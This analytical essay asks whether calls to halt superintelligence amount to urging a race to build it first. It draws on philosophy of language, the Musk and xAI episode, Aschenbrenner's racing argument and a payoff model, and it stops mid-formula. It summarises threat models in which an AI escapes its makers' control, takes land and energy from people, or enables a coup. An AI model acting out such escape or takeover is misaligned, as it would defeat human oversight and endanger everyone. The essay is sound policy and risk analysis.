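# Does warning against building advanced AI amount to urging a race to build it first?

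## What do critics infer from calls to stop building advanced AI?

Superintelligence usually means an AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Executives at some AI companies openly plan to build one. Some researchers and writers expect that such a system would escape its makers' control and could kill everyone, and a number of them ask that nobody build it, at least for now. One objection is that if the machine would be so powerful, and somebody is bound to build it, then the warning is a reason, or even a request, for our side to build it first. The step from "this is too dangerous to build" to "so build it first" can be called the race inference.

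The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes some confusion because its usage varies. It usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work a human can. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, uses it loosely for a system with a wide range of human-level abilities. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, reserves it for systems that rival the best humans at almost any task. Critics of the campaigners often write "AGI" where the campaigners would write "superintelligence".

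### Why some people expect to lose control

Alignment means making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. Loss of control means that an AI acts against those intentions and nobody can stop it. The best-known recent case for expecting loss of control is the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

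Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI models. Engineers begin with billions of random numbers, the model's weights, and an automatic process adjusts each one repeatedly to make correct outputs more likely, so nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares this to watering a plant while knowing little about its DNA. The training rewards behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it only loosely determines a model's underlying drives. They draw an analogy with evolution. Humans who sought out energy-rich food survived, and their descendants, who inherited a taste for sweetness, invented sucralose, which contains no energy. They argue that a superintelligence with a similarly odd aim would pursue it as persistently as a chess engine pursues a win, and would take land and energy from people without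 malice, much as people take forest from orangutans. In their view, people would lose because the machine would think faster, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human had foreseen.

Kraus doubts several of these steps. AI developers can pause development to run tests, whereas nobody did that during evolution. Intelligence is also different from power, so tighter security at biology laboratories and data centres might defeat even a very clever system, and weaker AI models may help to align stronger ones. Many specialists put the danger far below certainty. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) cites a late 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 AI experts, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5%. Whether the race inference is at all convincing depends a good deal on whether the risk is closer to 5% or to certainty.

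### What the campaigners ask for

Critics have mostly had two texts in mind. The first to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), which has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules. Other AI research could continue; the signatories asked only for a "stepping back from the dangerous race" towards ever-larger models.

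Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute addressed the worry that a pause would let other countries catch up. It answered that nobody "wins" by developing AI that may prove uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for anyone to close the gap. The second answer is a small concession, since it matters only to readers who want to keep a lead.

Yudkowsky and Soares go much further. They write that if anybody, in any country, builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge at all close to today's, the result will be the death of every person on the planet. They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. In their book's online *Resources for Chapter 13*, they therefore call on humanity to "globally ban advanced AI development" and keep the ban in place for a long time.

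In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another page of the online supplement, they propose that governments carry out the ban by halting production of specialised AI chips, inspecting the data centres that hold the existing ones and outlawing the publication of certain research. They accept in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* that the treaty's signatories might have to use military force against a state that pressed ahead. People could keep today's chatbots, according to *Can a technology really be stopped?*, but the ban would not permit building superintelligence, even more slowly. Albergotti reports that the two would close even Safe Superintelligence, the company that former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever started.

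Other proposals lie between a six-month pause and a ban lasting decades. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) lists signatories including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. In November 2025 MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues asked the major powers for a deal to spread the development of superintelligence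 over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

None of these texts contains a request to build superintelligence first. Critics who find one there have to supply some further step.

### The step to "build it first"

A software sceptic who blogs as Internet of Bugs has written the step out in full. In early 2026 internetofbugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, summarised the case for a ban as far as its conclusion, that superintelligence must be made illegal, and then remarked: "The Doomers wisely stop here". ("Doomer" is the critics' label for people who think advanced AI may kill everyone.) The blogger then carried the reasoning on:

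1. No law can bind every country that is able to build superintelligence.
2. Even if every country passed such a law, nobody could verify compliance, because an AI project gives off no telltale signal as a nuclear test does.
3. If a hostile group obtains a superintelligence, everyone else is helpless against it.
4. Only another superintelligence could compete with it.
5. So people "on our side" must get there faster than everyone else, and hope that they can work out how to control what they have built.

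On this account, the warning protects Silicon Valley companies from attempts to slow them down, because fear of superintelligence becomes an argument that a slowdown would let China build it first.

Critics with different politics have reached similar conclusions. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who attacks the movement from the left, argued in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that many people who fear AGI also think somebody will build it eventually, "So it might as well be them". Landau-Taylor, who thinks AI regulation is harmful, wrote in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that the campaigners "have caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". Christopher Moonlight read the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the complaint of a privileged class, and explained the alarm in *If You Build It, Their Monopoly Dies* (2026)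 by writing that "they are worried about their monopoly dying".

### Four different claims

These critics make different accusations that are easy to mistake for one. The table lists four claims that "they are really telling people to build it" can mean.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The warning tells hearers, openly or by hint, to build it first | The speaker's words, and what hearers can reasonably take the speaker to convey |
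| Logic | Anyone who accepts the warning's premises has reason to build first | The premises, plus any others that the argument needs |
| Effect | The warning has led hearers to build, or will | What hearers did, and what they would have done without it |
| Motive | The speaker wants the thing built, or sold | The speaker's interests, conduct and statements elsewhere |

An everyday case shows that some of the four claims can be true without the others. A minister announces that petrol is short and asks drivers not to hoard it, and the announcement causes long queues at the pumps that afternoon. The claim about effect is therefore true. The claim about logic may be true as well, because a driver who learns that petrol is short has some reason to fill the tank. But the minister did not ask anyone to hoard, and the queues are not evidence that the minister profits from petrol sales.

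The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes no exception for whoever builds first. "Anyone" includes the reader's own country, and "everyone" includes the builder. A critic could still argue that the title implies support for a race, but would then have to explain why readers should infer this when the book's two writers have plainly rejected it. On a web page headed *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, they answer "No" and add that it makes no difference who wins.

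If the title's premise is true, everyone dies whether our side or a rival builds advanced AI. Building it first therefore gains nothing over letting a rival build it, and rules out the only outcome that avoids those deaths, in which nobody builds it. The blogger's five steps reach a different conclusion because the last one adds the hope that "our side" might control its own machine, which the book's thesis denies for present methods. That hope is much easier to hold for someone who puts the danger at 5%. Milder warnings therefore support the race inference better than the book's title does, which is a problem for critics who use the book as their example.

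A warning against building advanced AI could still encourage a race, because people often act on only part of what they hear. A head of government might remember from the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* only that "it" must be immensely powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this possibility. They describe a leader who believes that AI has a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and they grant that such a leader might be reckless enough to try building it. They propose persuading the leader that the odds are far worse. Whether that would work depends on how governments behave, which a close reading of the title cannot settle.

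DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so the book, published in September 2025, played no part in starting any of them. Torres, in 2024, and Landau-Taylor, in January 2025, were criticizing Yudkowsky's earlier work and the circle around it. They may be right, but their evidence shows nothing about what the title means and only a little about what the book will lead people to do, since its audience of voters and officials is very different from the small group of technologists who read Yudkowsky in the 2000s.

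The two writers do have interests in the matter, since they have a book to sell and its website carries an appeal for donations to MIRI. But those are interests in attention and money for a campaign, while Moonlight's talk of a monopoly requires an interest in owning or selling a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's stated aim for the book also fits the charge badly. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* (2025) repeats his remark to the New York Times that only "an effective international treaty shutting A.I. down" would make the book a success. People can misstate their aims, so this is evidence but not proof.

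Proving that someone had a bad motive for predicting danger from AI would not make the prediction less likely to be true. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some company executives may be exploiting talk of danger to promote their products, but answer that this has no bearing on how smart machines would behave.

### Who is speaking

The executives in that last example belong to a different group from Yudkowsky and Soares, and much of the problem with the race inference comes from treating the groups as one. People who describe superintelligence as enormously powerful fall into at least three groups.

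Campaigners for a halt ask that nobody build advanced AI, themselves included. The leaders of some AI companies warn of extinction while their staff develop more capable models. Lennard (2026) notes in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that in September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX all urged a slowdown in the technology their own companies were developing. She also asks whether the talk is hype to attract investors. Others, most prominently Donald Trump, advocate winning the race and think the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest. *Please don't win the AI race*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that opposes this view, quotes Trump as saying "America is going to win it" and traces the same view to the leading American AI companies.

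People who want to win the AI race openly argue for building advanced AI first. Companies that warn about advanced AI while building it can fairly be described as doing something close to that, whatever their leaders say. Critics also attribute this position to people who campaign to stop development, based on a few recurring inferences.

Critics most often use a shared label to link calls to stop building advanced AI with a race to build it first. Torres applies "doomer" to Yudkowsky, who wants the large computer farms shut down, and also counts Amodei, Altman, Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg among people with "doomer concerns". The explanation that they might as well be the ones to build the first AGI is plausible for people who founded AI companies, but the shared label extends it to Yudkowsky, who asks every such company to close.

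Other critics attribute the forecast to the AI industry. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are "those building the very systems they warn against", and gives Altman and Musk as examples. That is defensible as a claim about who is loudest. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), makes the broader claim that the industry imposed the story of extinction. Yet the people Ball names as having told it include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom was running an AI company. Ball's article opens with Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had just left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked in the industry, but Coxon's stated reason for leaving was that the two companies were not acting responsibly,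 so it would be strange to read the accusation as advertising for Anthropic.

Critics may also attribute a message to campaigners because their work helps spread it. The Internet of Bugs blogger writes that groups like ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, are "in effect pushing" Silicon Valley's message that America has to beat China. The words "in effect" make this a claim about consequences, and it might be true, but readers who miss those words will think that ControlAI wants America to win the race.

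These categories describe what people say and do, and some people fit more than one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute and was among the first to sign its 2023 letter, but he had also invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Musk signed the letter too and announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later. Critics can fairly ask about motive in such cases, and the answer may be unflattering, but it does not apply to the letter itself. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting a few experts, and by the institute's account the other signatories first learned of it when they were asked to sign.

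## Can an explicit call to stop mean "build it first"?

The Internet of Bugs blogger concedes that campaigners for a halt don't say "build it first". If they are telling people to do so anyway, they must be implying it. People imply things constantly, and philosophers of language have worked out in some detail how they do it.

### How people convey more than they say

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines two people talking about a friend who has started work at a bank. One asks how he is getting on, and the other answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but the hearer will suspect that the speaker is suggesting something more, perhaps that the friend is easily tempted by other people's money. Grice calls this further content an implicature.

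Hearers can recover it because they assume that speakers usually cooperate. Grice describes this cooperation in a few rough maxims: give as much information as the purpose requires, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break one of them, the hearer looks for a belief the speaker might hold that would make it sensible. Suppose a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be useless if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the passer-by implicates that it is open, or at least may be. The passer-by must also expect that the driver can work this out. Hearers may grasp the implied meaning by intuition, but Grice counts it as a conversational implicature only if they could support the intuition with an argument like this.

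Speakers can cancel an implicature, but not what they have said. After saying there is a garage round the corner, the passer-by can add "but I think it's shut" without contradiction, whereas adding "but there isn't one" would be a contradiction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a speaker's cautious remark about seeing something red seems to hint at doubt, and the speaker removes the hint by adding "I do not mean to imply" that there is any.

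### Working through "nobody should build this"

The word "nobody" covers the speaker and the hearer's side, as "anyone" does in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A hearer can work out what else the sentence conveys by asking what the speaker must think for it to be worth saying.

Someone who calls for a halt to building a machine must think that somebody might manage to build it, since people don't campaign against machines they believe are impossible. They must also think that building it would be very bad, and probably that the hearer can do something to prevent it. Critics are therefore right that a warning against a machine conveys that the machine is possible and matters a great deal, even if the warner never says so. Often the warner does say so. In their FAQs on the 2023 letter, staff at the Future of Life Institute answered the complaint that the letter fuels hype by saying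 they assume AGI is possible and will come sooner than many expected.

But "build it first" does not follow in the same way. A call to stop makes sense if the speaker wants nobody to build the machine, so the hearer has no reason to look for another meaning. A lifeguard who shouts that nobody should swim here conveys that the water is dangerous, and perhaps that people have been trying to swim. A bather who takes this to mean "get in before the others do" has misunderstood, and none of Grice's maxims supports that reading.

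Another check is to state the supposed implicature alongside the sentence. The passer-by can say "there is a garage round the corner, and it's open", but a campaigner who said "nobody should build this, and you should build it before anyone else" would contradict herself.

A weaker version involves no contradiction: "Nobody should build this, but if somebody is going to, it had better be us." Some people believe exactly that, but the second half is a separate opinion that a call to stop doesn't imply. Similarly, someone who says that nobody should drive drunk hasn't said who should drive if a drunk person must. A critic who attributes the weaker version to a campaigner therefore needs evidence from the campaigner's other statements, and Yudkowsky and Soares have explicitly rejected that version.

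Their denial also affects what the warning conveys. In Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature, one step is that the speaker "has done nothing to stop me thinking" the further thing, and the last is that the speaker intends the hearer to think it "or is at least willing to allow" it. On this account, a campaigner who knew that most hearers took the warning as encouragement to build, and did nothing to correct them for years, would come closer to conveying that encouragement. I think this is the most promising argument for a critic who wants to make the claim about meaning, but an explicit denial blocks it. For the 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute's remark that nobody "wins" has the same effect.

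### Urging a race and causing one

People who hear a call to stop can still go and build. In *How To Do Things with Words*, Austin distinguishes what a speaker does in saying something (an illocution) from the effect the speaker has by saying it (a perlocution). If I tell you "You can't do that", I am protesting, and the effect may be to stop you or only to annoy you. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), these distinctions now have something like canonical status.

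As a rough test, an act is an illocution if the speaker can name it while performing it, and a perlocution if not. People can say "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but not "I convince you that" or "I alarm you that", because convincing and alarming depend on what happens to the hearer. Urging a race is an illocution, like warning, while causing or provoking one is a perlocution. Landau-Taylor's charge that the campaigners brought about the fate they fear is a claim about a perlocution. It could be true even if every campaigner's sentence means only "stop", so quoting the sentences cannot refute it. Likewise, a race between companies does not prove that anybody urged it. Austin remarks that a judge who heard the words should be able to decide which illocution a speaker performed, but not which effects followed.

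Austin also allows that a speaker may produce an effect they intended not to produce. One of his examples is "I tried to warn him but only succeeded in alarming him".

On Austin's account, I have warned people only if they hear me and take my words in the right way; otherwise I have only tried to. By that test, nobody has yet warned the head of government who remembers only that the machine would be powerful. Clearer wording might help there, but it would do little about a leader who understands the warning and orders the machine built anyway.

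Those who replied to the 2023 letter had clearly understood it. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) collects some of the replies. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that year to speak about the dangers of AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would then happen in China. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the proposal "not plausibly implementable". Both took the letter as a request for a pause and objected that it would not happen or would not help. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, guessed that the people behind the letter probably meant it as "a conversation starter". This is a good Gricean inference, since they could hardly expect the laboratories to agree and so perhaps mainly wanted a debate. A call to stop can easily convey something weaker than its literal words, but Pichai's guess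 does not support reading it as conveying the opposite.

### When "stop" might not mean stop

These points support the claim that if a speaker plainly asks everybody to stop, and denies wanting anyone to go first, no reasonable hearer can take the speaker to mean "build it first". But speakers sometimes mean the opposite of what they say, so the claim needs testing against cases where they do.

The most obvious way for a call to stop to mean "build it first" is irony. In Grice's example, a man whose friend has just betrayed his secret to a business rival says "X is a fine friend". The remark works because the audience can see that he doesn't believe it, and knows that he knows they can see it. For a call to ban superintelligence to be ironic in this way, readers would have to know already that the writer wants superintelligence built, and the writer would have to rely on their knowing it.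 Critics like Moonlight think they have detected a hidden interest that most readers have missed, whereas irony depends on readers recognizing what the writer really means.

Coded speech can work even when some listeners don't know the code. Grice notes that two adults talking in front of a child may be deliberately obscure so that one understands the other and the child does not. Politicians can do something similar with plain words that have a second meaning for their supporters. A critic might suppose that a call for a ban works this way, reassuring the public while investors hear a promise of enormous power. But a code needs people who share it. The Future of Life Institute's advisers on the 2023 letter included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The critic would have to show that they or the institute's staff had agreed on a second meaning, or at least find an insider who took the letter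 as an instruction to build. An investor who got excited after reading it would not be enough, because that would show only the letter's effect and not a shared second meaning.

Bad faith is more common than either, but an insincere call to stop still means "stop". Suppose the head of an AI company publicly demands a worldwide halt while secretly planning to carry on. In Grice's terms, this speaker violates a maxim quietly and is liable to mislead people, whereas an ironist breaks one openly. The plan works only if rivals hear "stop" and stop. If they heard "build it first", they would speed up and the plan would fail.

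A call to stop that applies only to other people is an exception. If the head of a company says that its competitors should halt but leaves out her own company, hearers will notice the omission. She could easily have said "all of us", and the best explanation of why she didn't is that she means to continue. Hearers can then easily infer "we should be first". The strong claim therefore holds only for calls that include the speaker.

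The Future of Life Institute addressed its letter to "all AI labs" and asked that the pause include "all key actors", so its wording doesn't favor any developer. In practice, though, a rule that covers everyone can restrict some much more than others. The institute observed that only a very small pool of developers could train systems above the letter's GPT-4 limit. A company that had not yet trained anything, such as the one Elon Musk had just founded, could sign and give up nothing for six months.

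### Musk, the letter and xAI

Musk incorporated his AI company before he signed the letter. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* reports that a Nevada business filing lists him as director of X.AI Corporation and gives its founding date as 9 March 2023. The letter is dated 22 March, and Semafor reported that Musk was among more than 1,100 signatories by the morning of 29 March. The filing came to light in April, and Musk announced xAI publicly on 12 July. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, the live coverage of a later trial, reports that Musk signed shortly before he incorporated the company, but the filing shows that he incorporated it first.

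In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he quietly set up a rival company, "noisily supported" a moratorium that would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else caught up, and used the months before announcing his company to recruit researchers for it. OpenAI was Musk's competitor and his opponent in the lawsuit, so its account of his motives deserves some suspicion. Fortune (2023) quotes Reid Hoffman, who had less at stake in the case, as also looking "a little bit askance" at Musk's signature. Hoffman had sat on OpenAI's board and co-founded another AI company.

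The allegation about catching up is plausible but easy to exaggerate. xAI released its chatbot Grok seven months after the letter, and itself placed Grok between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pixel Envy's *Grok This* points out that the launch did not literally breach the letter, because the six months were over and Grok was weaker than the systems the letter covered, but says it made a mockery of the letter's intent. Grok's level suggests that the institute was roughly right to say that six months is too short for others to catch up. A pause would have narrowed OpenAI's lead over Musk but not ended it.

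Musk has given two explanations for signing. Mollman reports that in June 2023 he told a conference in France that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to say for the record that there should be one. If that is true, he can hardly have been counting on the pause to hold OpenAI back, but he also signed without expecting to have to do anything. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, one of the company's lawyers asked why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports his answer that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. That does not really answer the question. People who saw his name in March 2023 had no way of knowing that he had a competing company, and many would have given his signature less weight if they had known. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit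 (Tabios, 2026), but the verdict does not establish OpenAI's theory about why he signed.

The episode is decent evidence about Musk, who was quietly preparing to compete while asking others to pause. Given the dates, he may have been acting in bad faith, or he may have held the weaker view that nobody should press ahead but that, since everyone would, he had better join them.

Musk's founding of an AI company is very poor evidence about what the letter meant. Austin notes in a footnote that if you throw a tomato at a political meeting, people will infer that you object and guess at your beliefs, but that doesn't make the throw true or false. Musk's conduct likewise lets people guess at his reasons for signing, but it doesn't change what the letter asked for. He also founded the company thirteen days before the date on the letter, so the letter cannot have given him the idea. Semafor reported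 other signatures from DeepMind researchers, who were asking for a pause that would have bound their own employer, and from Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, who said he did not agree with everything in the letter. The institute later admitted that the early list included false names, though Musk's remarks in France leave little doubt that his signature was real.

### The hearer who sees a business plan

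Earlier warnings might have given somebody the idea of building it. In 2023, people who mostly share the fear of advanced AI discussed this possibility online, partly because Sam Altman had credited Yudkowsky with a role in OpenAI's creation. The essay that began the discussion compared talk of doom and progress in AI to the toxoplasma parasite, which makes infected rats less afraid of cats. Rats and cats look like enemies, but the parasite depends on both as hosts. The essayist suggested that alarm about AI may similarly draw attention and talent to the field, and that each new advance then produces more alarm. The essayist was not sure there was enough evidence that this picture was true or useful, and added that it has no bearing on whether the predictions of doom are correct.

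One participant imagined a conversation that worried them. Somebody warns that a machine smarter than humans could kill everyone. The listener sees a business opportunity, because anything powerful enough to kill everyone must be powerful enough to make its owners billionaires. When reminded of the danger, the listener dismisses it, saying that somebody else will build the machine otherwise.

This hearer has understood the warning and has an answer to it. Austin would say that the speaker succeeded in warning but had an effect the speaker did not want. The hearer's argument for building depends on two claims the speaker did not make, that the profits are worth having and that a rival is bound to go ahead. A critic can still fairly complain that the speaker should have foreseen this effect. That complaint is sometimes serious, but it accuses the speaker of carelessness, which is different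 from secretly urging a race and much less serious.

Another participant, exasperated by this idea, asked what anyone is supposed to say if warning that a thing may doom us all only makes people want to build it faster. The commenter compared it to the cartoon routine in which Bugs Bunny and Daffy Duck argue over whether it is duck season or rabbit season, and Bugs suddenly switches sides to trick Daffy into arguing for his own shooting. The commenter thought silence would not help, because companies would build the machine anyway, perhaps a little more slowly, and nobody would have raised the alarm. Playing down what AI can do, so that investors lose interest, would be a lie that people would soon see through. And if the attraction always outweighs the fear, the commenter argued, the problem never had a solution and the person giving the warning is not to blame for failing to find one.

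The commenter is right that a rule against warnings that might attract somebody would forbid almost any warning about a powerful technology. People who warned about earlier weapons faced the same difficulty, called an attention hazard. But warners have more choices than the commenter allows. They can address legislators before investors, and spend fewer words on how powerful the machine would be and more on why its owner would not control it. Several others in the discussion thought the argument was out of date, at least as a reason for keeping quiet. They said that by 2023 the prospect of profit was already drawing so many people into AI that no warning could add many more.

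## If the danger is real, is that a reason to build it first?

Like the listener who saw a business plan in the warning, governments can argue that the danger is a reason to build advanced AI first. Their version is weightier because it appeals to national survival rather than profit. If their argument is sound, critics are right that anyone who accepts the warning has a reason to race, whatever the person giving it intended.

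### The premises

The Internet of Bugs blogger's version ended with the hope that "our side" could control what it had built. With control stated as a premise, the argument goes like this:

1. Superintelligence would give whoever controls it decisive power over everyone else.
2. Somebody is going to build it.
3. Whoever builds it first will control it.
4. We would use that power better than our rivals would.
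5. So we should build it first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out a similar argument in order to attack it. By AGI they mean AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. They say people who favour racing assume that AGI is feasible soon and that controlling it while competitors do not would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. These people also assume that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. The list does not separately include the assumption that whoever builds AGI could control it, but it should, because that is the premise Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

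People who warn about superintelligence do supply part of the argument for building it first. Yudkowsky and Soares think the machine would be powerful enough to kill everyone, but the first premise also requires that somebody could direct that power. They agree that somebody might build it but deny that anybody must, and they write on their web page about "good guys" that stopping "might not even be all that hard". Since they expect nobody to be using the machine, they have no reason to discuss who would use it best.

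Besides doubting present techniques, they point out that people usually solve problems of this kind by trial and error, which won't work if the first serious error kills everyone. They compare AI engineers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who had a well-understood machine and safety manuals, even though they neglected the manuals. They write that "the AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest", so in their view a builder's good intentions don't make the AI any safer.

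A government that cites Yudkowsky and Soares as its reason for building first accepts their claim that the machine would be powerful, but its belief that the machine would obey comes from somebody else. Most people who argue seriously for racing expect that the builder would probably keep control, and on that view all the premises of the argument for racing still hold.

### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

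In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for building advanced AI first. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he accepts that superintelligence could go badly wrong and argues that the United States must develop it first partly for that reason.

Aschenbrenner begins with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000. He expects billions of automated scientists to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even, in his view, let the leading country find and disable a rival's nuclear forces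 before they could fire.

Aschenbrenner also thinks China could catch up. It had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might construct larger data centres. It could also steal the algorithms, or a finished model, from badly guarded American laboratories. He thinks it matters a great deal who wins, because a dictator with superintelligence would have police and soldiers who never disobey, and could rule permanently.

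He argues that with a two-year lead, America could stop for six months at the most dangerous point to work on keeping AI under control, whereas with a two-month lead it would have to press ahead. Once America was clearly going to win, he says, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for accepting limits on superintelligence.

He considers a treaty before that point "fanciful". A government that understood AI well enough to fear it, he writes, would also understand that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good. In this considered version of the race inference, a warning that convinces a government to fear AI also tempts it to build AI first.

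Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a six-month pause is worth little if the problem takes decades to solve. Much of the disagreement about strategy is therefore about engineering. Aschenbrenner's plan has some appeal if a two-year lead is enough time to learn to control a superintelligence, but otherwise the lead only determines which country makes the fatal mistake of building one it can't control.

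### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant most of Aschenbrenner's assumptions but reject his conclusion. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they assume, as he does, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that the same assumptions that make the race seem necessary also make it self-defeating.

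Katzke and Futerman start with the risk of war. If an American project threatened to cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional missiles, hoping the fighting would stay limited. They see only a few ways for America to avoid this. China might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then America would have nobody to race. America might keep the project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or China might believe it could still win, and so prefer competing to attacking.

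That last possibility is a problem for Aschenbrenner. A rival that thinks it can still win would be too close behind for America to spend two years on safety, while a rival two years behind would have every reason to attack. He recognizes this and expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at the outset. He would offer the loser a deal to calm it, but he would do so just when the loser had least to lose by attacking.

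The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped. They add that a lead can be decisive only if capabilities grow very fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control the AI. They don't estimate how likely loss of control is.

Finally, they ask who "we" are. The company, project leader or officials in charge of an obedient superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and could probably carry out a coup. A race would require them to build it quickly and in secret. Americans who prefer an American superintelligence to a Chinese one assume the few people in charge would hand power back.

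Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they expect others to. They say that any non-negligible chance of disaster gives both countries this preference, but that depends on how much each country values winning. One of their own examples is a hard case. Suppose America thinks that it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America does not. If America considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20% risk, so America builds. It would be better off still if it could reduce the 20% chance of China building to almost nothing.

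### A model with numbers

A small model helps to show which beliefs support building first. We and a rival each decide once whether to build superintelligence, without knowing the other's decision. Let p be the chance that whoever builds keeps control. The payoffs are invented. We get 100 if we control the machine, 20 if the rival does, 60 if nobody builds, and 0 if the builder loses control, which ruins both sides. The rival has the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

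If only we build, we get 100 with probability p and otherwise nothing, an average of 100p. If only the rival builds, we average 20p. If both build, each side is equally likely to be first, so we average half of 100p plus half of 20p, or 60p. If neither builds, we get 60 for certain.

| Our average payoff | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| We build | 60p | 100p |
| We hold back | 20p | 60 |

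If the rival builds, we do better by building too, because 60p is more than 20p whenever p is above zero. If the rival holds back, we do better by building only if 100p is more than 60, so p must be above 0.6.

When p = 0.8, building gets us 80 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 48 instead of 16 if it builds too. Each side therefore builds, regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 48 when they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people usually have it in mind when they say that nobody can safely stop.

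When p = 0.3, if the rival holds back, we get 30 by building and 60 by holding back. If the rival builds, we get 18 by building and 6 by holding back. Each side's best reply is now to copy the other, and both prefer that neither builds. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Neither side is still tempted to exploit the other's restraint, though either may still build out of fear that the other will.

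The dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe fit into the same model if p stands for the chance of avoiding all of them. A country with a five-in-six chance of avoiding war, the same chance of keeping control and the same chance of preserving its democracy would avoid all three dangers only about 58% of the time, just under the 60% line. This assumes the end of democracy is as bad as extinction, which most people would dispute, but it shows how risks that look ordinary separately can combine into a large one.

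### How likely is the rival to build?

Governments have to guess what a rival will do. Let q be the probability that the rival builds. Building then gets us 60p with probability q and 100p otherwise, an average of p(100 − 40q). Holding back gets us 20p with probability q and 60 otherwise, an average of 20pq + 60(1 − q). Building is better when

p > 60(1 − q) / (100 − 60q).

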